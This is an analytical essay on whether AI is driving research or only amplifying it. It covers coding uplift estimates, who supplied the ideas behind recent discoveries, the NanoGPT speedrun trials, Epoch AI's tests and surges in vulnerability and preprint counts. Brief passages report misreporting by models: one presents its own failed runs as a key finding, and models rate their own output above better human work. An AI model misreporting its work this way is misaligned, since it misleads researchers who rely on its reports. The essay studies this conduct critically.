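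For researchers who used to spend half their time coding, the simplest version gives the uplift of 2.83 (8^0.5) already mentioned. An obvious objection is that extra code may be of little use without more of everything else that research involves. Kwa therefore varies σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and other research work. If AI makes coding *g* times as fast per hour and nothing else any faster, a researcher who divides the time sensibly gets an uplift of

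*U* = [β·*g*^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

where β is the share of time that coding took before AI. The amount of code rises by a factor of *M* = *g*^σ/*U*^(σ−1). Nobody outside Anthropic has measured *g*, but *M* is 8, so Kwa can solve for *U* at each value of σ.

The uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work. If it is a poor substitute (σ = 0.5), researchers have little use for more code and spend the time they save on other things, so coding falls from 50% of their time to 17%. To produce eight times as much code in those hours, they need AI to make coding about 23 times as fast, and the time this frees gives an uplift of 2.75. If code is an excellent substitute (σ = 3), researchers spend 95% of their time coding, AI needs to make them only 4.2 times as fast at it, and the uplift is 3.07.

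Kwa noticed that this stability is partly a coincidence. Close to σ = 1, the change in the logarithm of *U* is approximately

β(1 − β)·[−ln *M* + (ln *M*)²/2]·(σ − 1)

and the term in square brackets is zero when ln *M* is 2, that is, when *M* is *e*² or about 7.4. The reported 8 happens to be close to that. If the true figure were 3 or 30, the choice of σ would matter more.

The data also seem to rule out the strict bottleneck of Amdahl's law. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and researchers had been spending half their time coding, even infinitely fast coding could only double the amount of code they wrote. Researchers who divided their time sensibly would have stopped well short of eight times as much code.

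#### What could bring the figure below two

AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Kwa accounts for this by assuming that the speed-up for important code is the cube root of the speed-up for unimportant code. If the two kinds took equal time before AI, AI speeds up unimportant code about 23 times and important code 2.8 times, and the uplift falls to about 2.5. The uplift ranges from 2.3 to 2.7 across the splits that Kwa finds plausible.

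AI may also write more lines of code than people do for the same task. Among ten developers in METR's 2025 trial, the average code change was 1.2 to 2.6 times as long when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the recent growth, because AI was already writing most of the code throughout the period when output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times in mid-2026.

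Researchers may be writing code that isn't worth having. Kwa lists examples from METR, including a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depended on one another. The model assumes that people stop coding when their time would be better spent elsewhere. They may not, because coding with AI is fun and the developers in the 2025 trial couldn't tell that it was slowing them down.

The assumed share of time spent coding matters as much as any of these. If coding took 30% of a researcher's time before AI instead of 50%, the simple formula gives 8^0.3, or about 1.9. Adding the correction for longer code lowers this to 1.6. Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 is reasonable, and AI may well help with other tasks too, which would raise it. But several moderate corrections together could bring the gain below two.

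### More activity than finished work

Code is an intermediate product, so the increase in finished work is a better measure of how much researchers gain from AI. At Anthropic, human review of code has become a bottleneck, and staff using AI come up with far more tools and projects than the company can pursue. If each doubling of code brought only 20% more finished work, for example, eight times as much code would produce about 1.7 times as much finished work.

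Automatic checks can't fully replace the reviewers yet. Claude now reads proposed changes as well, but Anthropic estimates that this would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents in its chat service. In March, METR reported on changes that recent AI agents had written for a standard set of coding problems. It found that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. Coding activity is also growing, probably faster than the amount of useful software. GitHub, where most of the world's developers store their code, received about one billion commits (saved changes) in 2025 and was on pace for about 14 billion in 2026.

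### Which results would point to a replacement?

METR's trials compared tasks done with AI to tasks done without it, and the polls asked staff to imagine a similar comparison. A good tool should also produce gains in such comparisons, so a twofold or threefold gain only slightly favours general research automation. A tenfold gain across the whole job would be much stronger evidence, because AI would probably have to be doing most of the work. But the measurement would have to cover work that people had planned to do anyway and count finished results, and the poll answer of 12 doesn't meet those conditions.

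A more decisive experiment would take away the researcher instead of the AI. The experimenter could randomly assign projects to AI alone or to AI with a researcher, then have experts rate the results without knowing which was which. If AI is a tool, most projects without a researcher should fail or stray from their goals. If it can replace researchers, adding one should make little difference. A company could run a milder version by halving the staff on randomly chosen projects, keeping their computing power the same, and checking whether output fell.

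Anthropic similarly gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speedups depend heavily on how slow the original code is, but on this narrow task the AI works alone and far outperforms the person. People still choose the goal and decide what counts as success.

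Anthropic rates AI's role across its research on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude was doing 26% of the work at the level called "leads". At this level, Claude completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person oversees it, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area.

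How close that 26% is to replacing researchers depends on how often the overseers intervene. Anthropic could remove them and lose little if they almost never change anything, but it still needs its researchers if they rescue one project in three. Anthropic says that its staff correct or take over from Claude less often than a year ago, and that in May Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of coding sessions on the most open-ended problems, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Another Claude model judged whether the sessions succeeded, and staff chose which problems to hand over. A success rate close to 100% on randomly chosen research projects, judged by people, would be very hard to explain if AI were only a tool.

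## Who supplies the ideas, and does one system work in many fields?

For a single discovery, it is sometimes possible to find out which parts of the thinking the AI did, which a success rate doesn't show. The origin test is to ask who chose the problem, who had the main idea, who carried it out and who checked the result. If progress is tool-amplified, we would expect people to choose the problems and have the ideas while AI does much of the labour. Under general research automation, we would expect AI to do most of the work at every step.

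We would expect AI to write code and work through calculations whether it is driving research or only amplifying human work, so seeing it do so barely changes the odds. AI is much less likely to supply the main idea if it is only a tool, so its doing so is better evidence that it is driving research. Choosing a good problem would be stronger evidence still, but solutions to famous open problems can't provide it, because people posed those problems long ago. Checking is weak evidence in mathematics, where software that is plainly a tool can verify a proof no matter who wrote it.

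The generality test is whether developers built the system for one field or made a general model that researchers use in many. A specialised system may outperform everyone at one job and still fit the tool explanation, because general research automation has to work across fields.

### AlphaFold and the hurricane model

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Finding one shape in a laboratory could take months or years. But people chose the problem, designed the neural network and trained it on shapes that others had found by experiment. Biologists still decide which proteins to look at and what to do with the answers. AlphaFold is therefore an extremely good instrument, and it can't do anything outside its field.

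AFP reported in November 2026 that three-day forecasts from DeepMind's hurricane model are, on average, as good as two-day forecasts from earlier models. That is a large gain, but people again picked the problem and designed a system for it. A hundred such systems in different fields would speed up science a great deal, though people would have to do that work for each one.

General models now also contribute to protein structure prediction, AlphaFold's field. Gene therapies can travel inside a protein shell called a capsid, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 found a new way to predict the structure of a whole capsid. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Mythos accurately modelled 28 of the 34 capsids it attempted. The new method may be as specialised as AlphaFold, but a general model devised it, whereas DeepMind's researchers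 devised AlphaFold. An analyst should therefore apply the generality test to whoever or whatever did the research, not to the resulting tool. How far the capsid work counts as automation also depends on who thought of looking for such a method and how many suggestions people made along the way.

### General models in mathematics

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows barely faster than *n*, eventually falling below *n* raised to any fixed power above 1, such as *n*^1.01. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model came up with an argument that disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder.

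The minimum spanning tree result is the clearest case of AI supplying the ideas, because the researchers have described their own part. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that finds one without random choices, in time that grows only in proportion to the size of the network. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month that the three described the main ideas as "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra, and said they had verified, simplified and clarified the work. Academics usually gain by claiming ideas for themselves, so this statement is more credible than a similar one from a company that sells the model.

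The Cohen–Lenstra conjecture is a set of predictions about the statistics of class groups, which are objects in number theory. Radar Digital reported that in December Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case by a team of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, with the mathematician Carlo Pagano guiding them. Guidance is hard to classify because it can include anything from the main idea to almost nothing, as when a mathematician only tells the agents to keep going. A mathematician who tells them to borrow a particular technique from a neighbouring field may have supplied the main idea in one sentence, even if the agents then write every page of the proof.

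The proof of the Riemann hypothesis raises the same difficulty. Zvi's *AI #196* credits it jointly to Claude and Levent Alpoge, which leaves open whether either could have succeeded alone. The first version ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and Anthropic later used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

| Discovery | Who posed the problem | Source of the main idea | Who checked it | Type of system |
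|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AlphaFold** | People | People, who designed the network | People, against laboratory results | Specialised |
| **Hurricane model** | People | People, who designed the model | People, against actual storms | Specialised |
| **Unit distance** | Erdős | OpenAI's model | Nine mathematicians | General |
| **Minimum spanning tree** | Computer scientists, decades ago | GPT-6.2 Astra | The three authors | General |
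| **Cohen–Lenstra case** | Mathematicians, in the 1980s | Agents with Pagano's guidance, in unclear proportions | A computer, for the main theorems | General model in a team of agents |
| **Riemann hypothesis** | Riemann | Claude and Alpoge, in unclear proportions | A computer | General |

AI now clearly supplies main ideas in some research, which would be surprising if it were only a tool. But none of these cases shows AI deciding what is worth working on. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because the question is already posed and a proof is either right or wrong.

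### How general are the general models?

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stronger safeguards against misuse. One of the company's engineers asked it to design an operating system. Starting from an empty folder, it coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a system that boots on a laptop. It scored 64.9% on a test with a simulated two-arm robot, up from 27.6% for its predecessor, and did better than most AI systems built to control robots. According to Hindustan Times, the model's robot skills improved even on tasks it had never explicitly trained for.

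Performance is uneven across fields. GPT-6 Astra scored only 29.8% on the same robot test, but OpenAI (2026) reports a perfect score for it on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.

Breadth is weak evidence on its own, because a computer is a general system too. A much better sign of general automation would be one model that supplies main ideas in several unrelated fields, without specialists rebuilding the software around it each time. The cases above come close, but they involve several models and mostly concern mathematics and computing. (How many discoveries there are in each field is a separate matter.)

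### Human and agent ideas in a public contest

Individual discoveries give little basis for comparing AI's ideas with people's. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in AI R&D, provides a longer history. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight specified chips. In *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, METR (2026) examined the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a speedup of about 31 times.

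METR's analyst used Claude Code, a coding agent, to help review the records and classify each idea by depth and origin. Shallow contributions were changes such as a software upgrade or an adjusted setting, and moderate ones were adaptations that took expertise. Deep contributions were novel or applied an idea from elsewhere in a non-obvious way, and breakthroughs were new research that others widely adopted. For origin, the analyst labelled each idea as imported directly from a paper or software library, adapted with significant changes, or invented in the contest.

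Most of the speedup came from unoriginal ideas. Imported ideas made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ones 3.0 times and invented ones 1.6 times (the factors multiply to give roughly the total). One contributor gained 30% mainly by switching to a newly released software library. But people also invented important things, such as Muon, a method of updating a model's parameters during training. It first appeared in the third record, and developers later used it in much larger models such as Kimi K2. Invention became more common as contestants caught up with published research, accounting for one of the first 20 records and a third of the later ones.

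Four records credited an AI agent alongside a person. All were real improvements, but METR rated them shallow to moderate and classed none as invented. One of the agents, Station, found that the software had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months.

Four records are too few to show that agents are less inventive than people. If each later record had a one-in-three chance of containing an invented idea, four chosen at random would contain none about 20% of the time. METR noted that the agents' contributions looked much like recent human ones. The records are also poor evidence for general automation, because teams built all four agents specifically for machine learning research and optimisation. Nobody outside those teams knows how much computing power the agents used or how closely people directed them.

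A model may appear to discover a trick that it read during training, in the contest's code or in a paper. An agent that starts from the latest record has no later winning entries to copy, but it can still draw on the rest of the machine learning literature it was trained on. People also use ideas from papers, and recalling an obscure result at the right moment can be valuable research work. But it shows less about whether a model could make progress where the literature has no answer.

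#### What happened when METR ran the agents itself

In July, METR (2026) followed up by running six general models on the contest, starting from a record set in March. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 produced apparent gains that vanished when METR repeated the measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a real speedup of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The models did not seem to have information about later human contributions, so METR regards these speedups as genuine discoveries.

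The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of the two leading models' ideas, but thought most of what they explored had little novelty and was "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them combinations of a few settings. One exception was a better way to load the data, which GPT-5.5 found by studying its own training logs. The maintainer called it the "coolest one" of the batch.

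METR estimates that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, to gain each further 1% of speed. A 1.5% gain was therefore worth about $3,750 of human work, well below the $10,000 budget. METR thinks its setup was inefficient, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of most runs' costs, but doubts that cheaper experiments would have produced much larger speedups.

These models are already old. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from the company Prime Intellect, reports a larger trial on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. The trial covered 153 runs by 18 models, which had no internet access. The best model, Claude Fable 5, cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap to the human record of 2,600. No run produced a fundamentally new method. Almost every model found the same winning ideas, and the best ones stood out by running better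 experiments, such as retesting ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe.

Epoch AI set a harder test of invention in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Models had to find a technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the paper's technique, an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This was only one technique, and a model might do better on another. But like the speedrun trials, the result indicates that agents could combine and tune known ideas before they could reliably invent new ones.

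Imported and adapted ideas produced most of the human speedup too, so this limitation matters less for the pace of research than for how long a speedup can last. In the speedrun, METR found that an invented improvement took roughly eight times as much effort as an imported one of the same size. A field that had used up the existing ideas would have to rely on invented ones.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

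Research organisations also need someone to plan projects and recognise what a result means. Epoch AI tested whether models can do this by giving them tasks from its own work and grading the results by the standards it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest. Each met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task.

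The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into usable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a text limit for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Its write-up presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, which might have misled a researcher who read nothing else.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard in the November round. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's capabilities index. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious weakness in a system that is supposed to check itself.

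GPT-6.2 Astra supplied the ideas for a famous algorithm but failed at planning a modest study at Epoch. This may be because the algorithm's developers had a precise problem and could tell whether the solution worked, while part of the job at Epoch was to decide what deserved attention. Epoch also counted every failure, whereas the mathematical results became known because they succeeded.

Epoch's test also has a selection problem. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart in one try most of the time, and it now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes tasks once models can do them, the remaining ones will always look hard. A better record of automation would keep the old tasks and show how many of them people no longer do.

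### Research can speed up without AI's ideas

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI staff who work on safety and post-training credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though AI helped carry them out. Pretraining specialists had developed some solutions jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas. Staff still thought they were better than AI at choosing promising directions, though one was not at all sure this would last.

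On the origin test, OpenAI's research is therefore still fairly close to the tool end, and OpenAI itself calls people central to the work. But this tells us little about how much faster the work is going, as *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues. It lists jobs such as writing code from rough instructions, fixing failed runs and spotting anomalies in data. Companies can train AI to do these jobs more easily than they can train it to have good research ideas, and doing them faster lets a researcher find out sooner whether an idea works.

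METR interviewed two leading speedrun contributors, who had both spent most of their time on ideas that failed, including about 20 hours of tinkering before one success. An AI that tested bad ideas quickly could save many of those hours, even if it never had a good idea itself. The savings would be limited, though, because carrying out the right idea was usually quick once they had it, and one of them said that the bottleneck was ideas, not computing power.

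### Why published discoveries mislead

Suppose a company tries its model on 1,000 open problems and announces only the ones it solves. If the model can solve half of such problems, the company will almost certainly have a success to announce. If it can solve only one in a thousand, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. An announced success is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely with the stronger model as with the weaker one. If the company had named one problem beforehand and the model had then solved it, that success would have been 500 times as likely with the stronger model (0.5 against 0.001).

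This is selection bias, and a report of one success can leave out a large number of other attempts. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two coding agents beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps, with one reaching 2,930. They made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. Prime Intellect disclosed that number, but most announcements of discoveries don't include the number of attempts. The Riemann hypothesis is less open to this objection because there are very few problems of that stature to choose from.

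People's failures go unpublished too, so it would be unfair to compare an AI's full record with a list of human successes. Announcements also miss some of AI's contributions, because a famous theorem credited to AI makes the news, while a chemist who gets a useful idea from a model may never mention it. Announcements could therefore exaggerate how reliable AI is and still understate how often it contributes.

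#### A fair sample of discoveries

A fair sample would be chosen before anyone knew which projects would succeed. Researchers in ten fields could register the questions they planned to study next year, and an independent body could draw 200 at random. It would assign half to people working without AI and half to one general model, with comparable budgets and no field-specific software. Both groups would publish every attempt, and the model's operators would also publish every instruction they gave it, so that readers could check whether their guidance had included the main idea.

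Judges would then rate the ideas blind, for novelty and usefulness. The sample would not have to be large. If a third of human results contain an invented idea and AI results did so at the same rate, the chance of finding none in a dozen AI results would be less than 1%, compared with 20% for the four speedrun records. To limit prior exposure, the organisers could include questions whose answers appeared only after the model's training. OpenAI did something like this when it tested GPT-6 Astra on software flaws from the previous three months.

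Prime Intellect's 153 runs are a useful example of how to check who supplies the ideas, because the company published the full traces, including failures, and gave the agents no internet access. But the runs covered a single problem with a numerical score, and the agents knew a better solution existed. The company also gave the most promising runs extra time after the first 24 hours, so the best scores are not typical of what a model achieves in one try.

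Even 200 registered projects would not test how well the model chooses problems, since people would have chosen them all. To test this, the organisers could ask both researchers and the model to propose questions, mix the proposals and fund a random selection. After a year or two, judges could compare the results of the researchers' questions with those of the model's.

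## Is discovery speeding up in many fields at once?

A specialised tool such as AlphaFold speeds up work in its own field, whereas general research automation should speed up discovery in many fields at about the same time. Hiring or a lucky breakthrough would not easily explain that pattern, because each usually helps one field at a time.

Some tools spread to many fields. Kusumegi (2025) lists the microscope, advances in computing and next-generation sequencers as earlier tools that shifted the frontier of research. Computers eventually reached almost every field, but that took decades, so how fast a tool spreads matters as much as the number of fields it reaches.

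Even general automation wouldn't reach every field in the same year. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, but testing a new battery may take months of charging and discharging, and a clinical trial can take years. Suppose AI makes thinking and calculation ten times faster but doesn't speed up physical work. By Amdahl's law, research that is 90% thinking and calculation goes 5.3 times faster, while research that is 20% thinking and calculation goes 1.2 times faster. The second gain could easily go unnoticed, so uneven timing doesn't by itself rule out general automation.

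But slow experiments can also be used to excuse any field's failure to speed up. The prediction is testable only if it includes the order in which fields should accelerate, starting with those where checks are quick and cheap. If the pace of progress in one of those fields doesn't increase, that counts against general automation.

### METR's search for a change of pace

In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (METR, August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush gathered every public series they could find that counts discoveries or scores progress, and checked whether the slope of each changed around January 2026. They were mainly interested in the overall pace, whether or not anyone had credited AI. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

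They found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, some acceleration in mathematics, and no clear acceleration in optimisation, which here means making algorithms faster or better. The table shows some of the data series.

| Series | Earlier pace | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flaws in curl**, a data transfer tool | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June | Sharp rise |
| **Flaws in OpenSSL**, encryption software | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August | Sharp rise |
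| **Flaws in Firefox** | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August | Sharp rise |
| **Flaws in Microsoft products** | 1,243 in 2025 | 1,927 by 11 August | Sharp rise |
| **Combinatorics preprints** | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July | Sharp rise, but in papers, which may not be discoveries |
| **Ben Green's 100 open problems** | Just under 2 solved a year | 3 solved, one of them in part | Possible rise |
| **The Open Problems Project**, 78 problems in geometry | 4 solved since 2010 | None | No clear rise |
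| **Stockfish**, a chess program | About 50 rating points a year | Similar | No rise |
| **Gurobi**, software for planning problems | 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster in 2022 to 2025 | No figure yet | No rise |
| **Matrix multiplication**, best proved exponent | Down 0.0024 since 2010 | Unchanged | No rise |

### Software vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, for example to break into a computer. Authorised organisations give each published vulnerability a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) number, which makes them easy to count.

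The rise has continued since METR's study. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* counts 17,001 published flaws in October 2026, four times as many as in October 2025. Flaws rated high or critical rose nearly fivefold, from 1,718 to 8,492, so the increase isn't mainly trivial bugs. In June the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams raised its forecast for the whole year to about 66,000, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026), but the total passed 100,000 on 13 November, according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026).

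AI's share of this is uncertain. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck thinks AI-driven searching accounts for most of it, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), but far fewer flaws are formally credited to AI. VulnCheck attributed 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of the year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026). That is about 3% of all the flaws published in those months. METR found an AI credit on only 1.3% of flaws at Microsoft. These percentages are probably far too low, since a company that finds a flaw in its own product has little reason to record which tool it used.

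Vulnerability counts have also jumped for reasons unrelated to AI. Jericho (2026) points to an increase of more than 6,000 from 2020 to 2021, followed by a slight fall. The Linux kernel team gives CVE numbers to many ordinary bugs, because any bug might affect security. In 2026, GitHub and VulnCheck added old records to the database, which inflates the totals.

To avoid some of this noise, Epoch AI (2026) counted only serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations. These organisations reported about 2,500 in July, five times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Better record-keeping can hardly explain the increase, though more people may have looked for flaws after hearing about Mythos.

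Many of these flaws had been in old code for years, which is a stronger reason for caution. The Times Leader editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* notes that AI makes it affordable to search old software that nobody had thought worth the cost. One Microsoft tool took about 22 minutes and $3.60 to verify each suspected flaw. When searching gets this cheap, discoveries surge while people clear the backlog, then fall to the rate at which new code introduces flaws.

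The monthly total rose by more than 2,000 in each of August, September and October, but by only about 200 in November. The smaller rise might be the start of such a fall, or it might equally reflect a shortage of people to check reports, and one month of data isn't enough to tell which.

The number of flaws that attackers use has grown much less than the number discovered. NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency confirmed 245 such flaws in 2025 and 283 so far in 2026. These counts may understate the importance of the new discoveries, because a dangerous flaw may never lead to an attack if the software's maker fixes it first, and attacks often come months after a flaw is published.

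AI has very probably sped up this field. But with evidence from only one field, a tool that is very good at finding bugs would explain the result just as well as a speedup across many fields.

### Mathematics

Mathematicians have long kept lists of open problems. A list drawn up years ago is a fairer test than a company's selection of its own successes, because nobody could have chosen the problems to suit AI.

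METR found that AI had helped to solve three problems on lists of open math problems in 2026, one on Stephen Smale's 1998 list and two on Ben Green's. People solved another of Green's problems that year, bringing his list's total to three. Mathematicians had solved 13 of Green's problems between 2019 and 2025. If solutions arrived at random at that average rate, we would expect three or more in over a quarter of years, so Green's list by itself is weak evidence of acceleration.

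METR's reconstruction of when Paul Erdős's many problems were solved shows solutions arriving faster in 2024 and faster again in 2026, when AI received credit for many of them. But it dates each solution by the year of the paper cited for it on Thomas Bloom's website, and Bloom warns against using the site as a record of when people solved problems. METR also has no good explanation for the 2024 rise.

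The evidence has become stronger since August. METR had set aside the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which date from 2000, as too few to show a trend, since mathematicians had solved only one. In the autumn of 2026, AI helped to settle two more, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. Even at three times the old pace, the probability of two solutions within three months would be well below one in a thousand.

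In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 families of results, including solutions to hundreds of open questions, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. When OpenAI published ten earlier results, Willison (2026) pointed out that nobody knew how many attempts had failed. This time OpenAI disclosed that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. If each family corresponds to one problem, the success rate was about 9%.

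OpenAI removed three manuscripts the next day after a sign error was found, and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results had versions a computer can check, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

Still, one evaluation produced hundreds of new results, which is far beyond the ordinary pace of mathematics. That pace may not last, because these problems had accumulated over many years and the model went through them all at once. If the same model tried the remaining problems again, it would probably solve far fewer. Lasting acceleration would require better models or new problems arriving faster.

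*Slopocalypse*, a blog post about the release, objects that solved problems are only a proxy for what mathematicians want, which is new understanding. In RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard makes the related complaint that AI-generated papers sometimes explain their results very badly. Bad explanations affect future research as well as taste, because mathematicians can't borrow methods from a proof they can't follow. Such a proof adds less to later progress than the count of solved problems suggests.

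### Why hasn't optimisation sped up?

METR found no clear change of slope in any of its seven optimisation series. We might still expect optimisation to accelerate as early as any field, because a computer can time a program or play thousands of test games without human help.

METR now counts five contributions credited to AI in the NanoGPT speedrun, but they account for a fairly small part of the total gain. In a similar contest using CIFAR-10, a set of small images, an AI system from the company Hiverge cut the record by about 23%, but people had made improvements of that size before. The Hutter Prize, a contest to compress a fixed piece of Wikipedia, has had no new record since October 2023, and improvements to a public library of planning problems peaked around 2020.

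METR found it puzzling that some fields have sped up more than others. In January, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported improving on the best known results for all five optimisation problems they tried, using a simple model and very little computing power. METR suggests four possible reasons for the difference: people may have spent more on AI in the faster fields, the problems there may suit AI better, discoveries in other fields may be secret, or the records in those other fields may be worse.

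Secrecy could plausibly explain a lack of public evidence for faster progress in AI R&D. Google DeepMind has reported that its AlphaEvolve system sped up one part of Gemini's software by 23%, and companies have probably made similar improvements that they haven't announced. Anthropic also limits how much its public Claude Fable 5 helps with developing leading AI models, so outside researchers get less help with these problems. Secrecy is a less plausible explanation in other fields. It is hard to see why anyone would hide improvements to a chess program, and Gurobi, which sells optimization software, advertises its speedups.

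Money could explain more of the difference. In April, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and there is no sign of comparable spending on chess programs. If money is the reason, a large and well-publicised effort to improve Stockfish should clearly speed up its progress.

Until someone tries, the flat trends are moderate evidence against general automation, at least by the public models available before August. A system that could replace researchers in most fields should have been able to make rapid progress on some of these problems, even at modest cost. The evidence is weaker for companies' internal models, and METR's series end before the strongest autumn models came out.

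### More papers, but how much more research?

Paper counts cover far more of science than lists of problems do. James Brand used them in *Where is the acceleration of science?* (June 2026) to look for an acceleration across fields. Brand examined about 20 years of records from arXiv, the main repository for preprints (papers that authors post before peer review), and sampled the full text of about 70,000 papers in mathematics, computer science, economics, finance and the natural sciences.

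Brand found that the number of papers in arXiv's AI category had more than quadrupled in recent years, while growth in other categories had accelerated only slightly and recently. The average number of papers per active author had grown smoothly, with no jump after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

Researchers who had posted before 2020 put their names on many more papers, but their output was flat when Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors. Larger teams can increase the number of papers each person is named on without any extra research. If four people who each used to write one paper alone put all four names on all four papers, each has four papers, but the total is still four.

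The papers did not contain more results either. The numbers of figures, tables and theorems per paper barely changed. Brand then had a language model look for mistakes in 4,800 proofs, expecting to find fewer in recent papers if authors were using AI to check their work. Errors were, if anything, more common in 2025, and some were algebra mistakes that a model could easily have caught.

Brand concluded that many researchers were probably not yet using AI for this, and suggested several bottlenecks. Researchers have limited attention for understanding what a model has done, those in experimental fields still have to run physical tests, and heavy use can cost more than $1,000 a month.

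Most of Brand's detailed evidence ends in 2025, and submissions to arXiv have since risen sharply. ArXiv received 9,869 papers in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024, an average increase of about 10% a year. The September total then grew by 30% in 2025 and by 51% in 2026, to 40,363. From October, arXiv limited each author to two submissions a month, according to The Insider (2026). Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv still received 42,000 papers that month.

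Over two years, submissions to arXiv's AI section grew more than sixfold, and submissions to its other sections roughly doubled. This looks like many fields speeding up at once, but a tool that only helped with writing could also raise the counts everywhere, so the simultaneous rise hardly favours general automation over tool-amplified progress. ArXiv's moderators also report more papers on very narrow topics and more projects split into several papers. Gault (2026) reports that the moderators are struggling to keep up.

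Researchers were already using AI for writing before the recent surge. In the peer-reviewed study *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for traces of language models in more than 1.1 million papers and preprints up to September 2024. They estimated that AI use had risen by about 22% in computer science papers and by at most 9% in mathematics papers and the Nature journals, according to Scimex's *Which scientists are using AI-generated language in their research papers?*.

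AI's contribution to each paper is better evidence of AI-driven acceleration than the number of papers. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026) reports that this share was up from 4% in April. Some of the increase may come from authors becoming more willing to admit using AI. Authors credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research in only 6% of the August preprints, and this figure is a better guide to how far AI had moved beyond editing and routine help. Similar data over time for chemistry, biology and economics would show whether such contributions are spreading, though the data would still depend on authors' honesty.

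### A materials study that looked decisive

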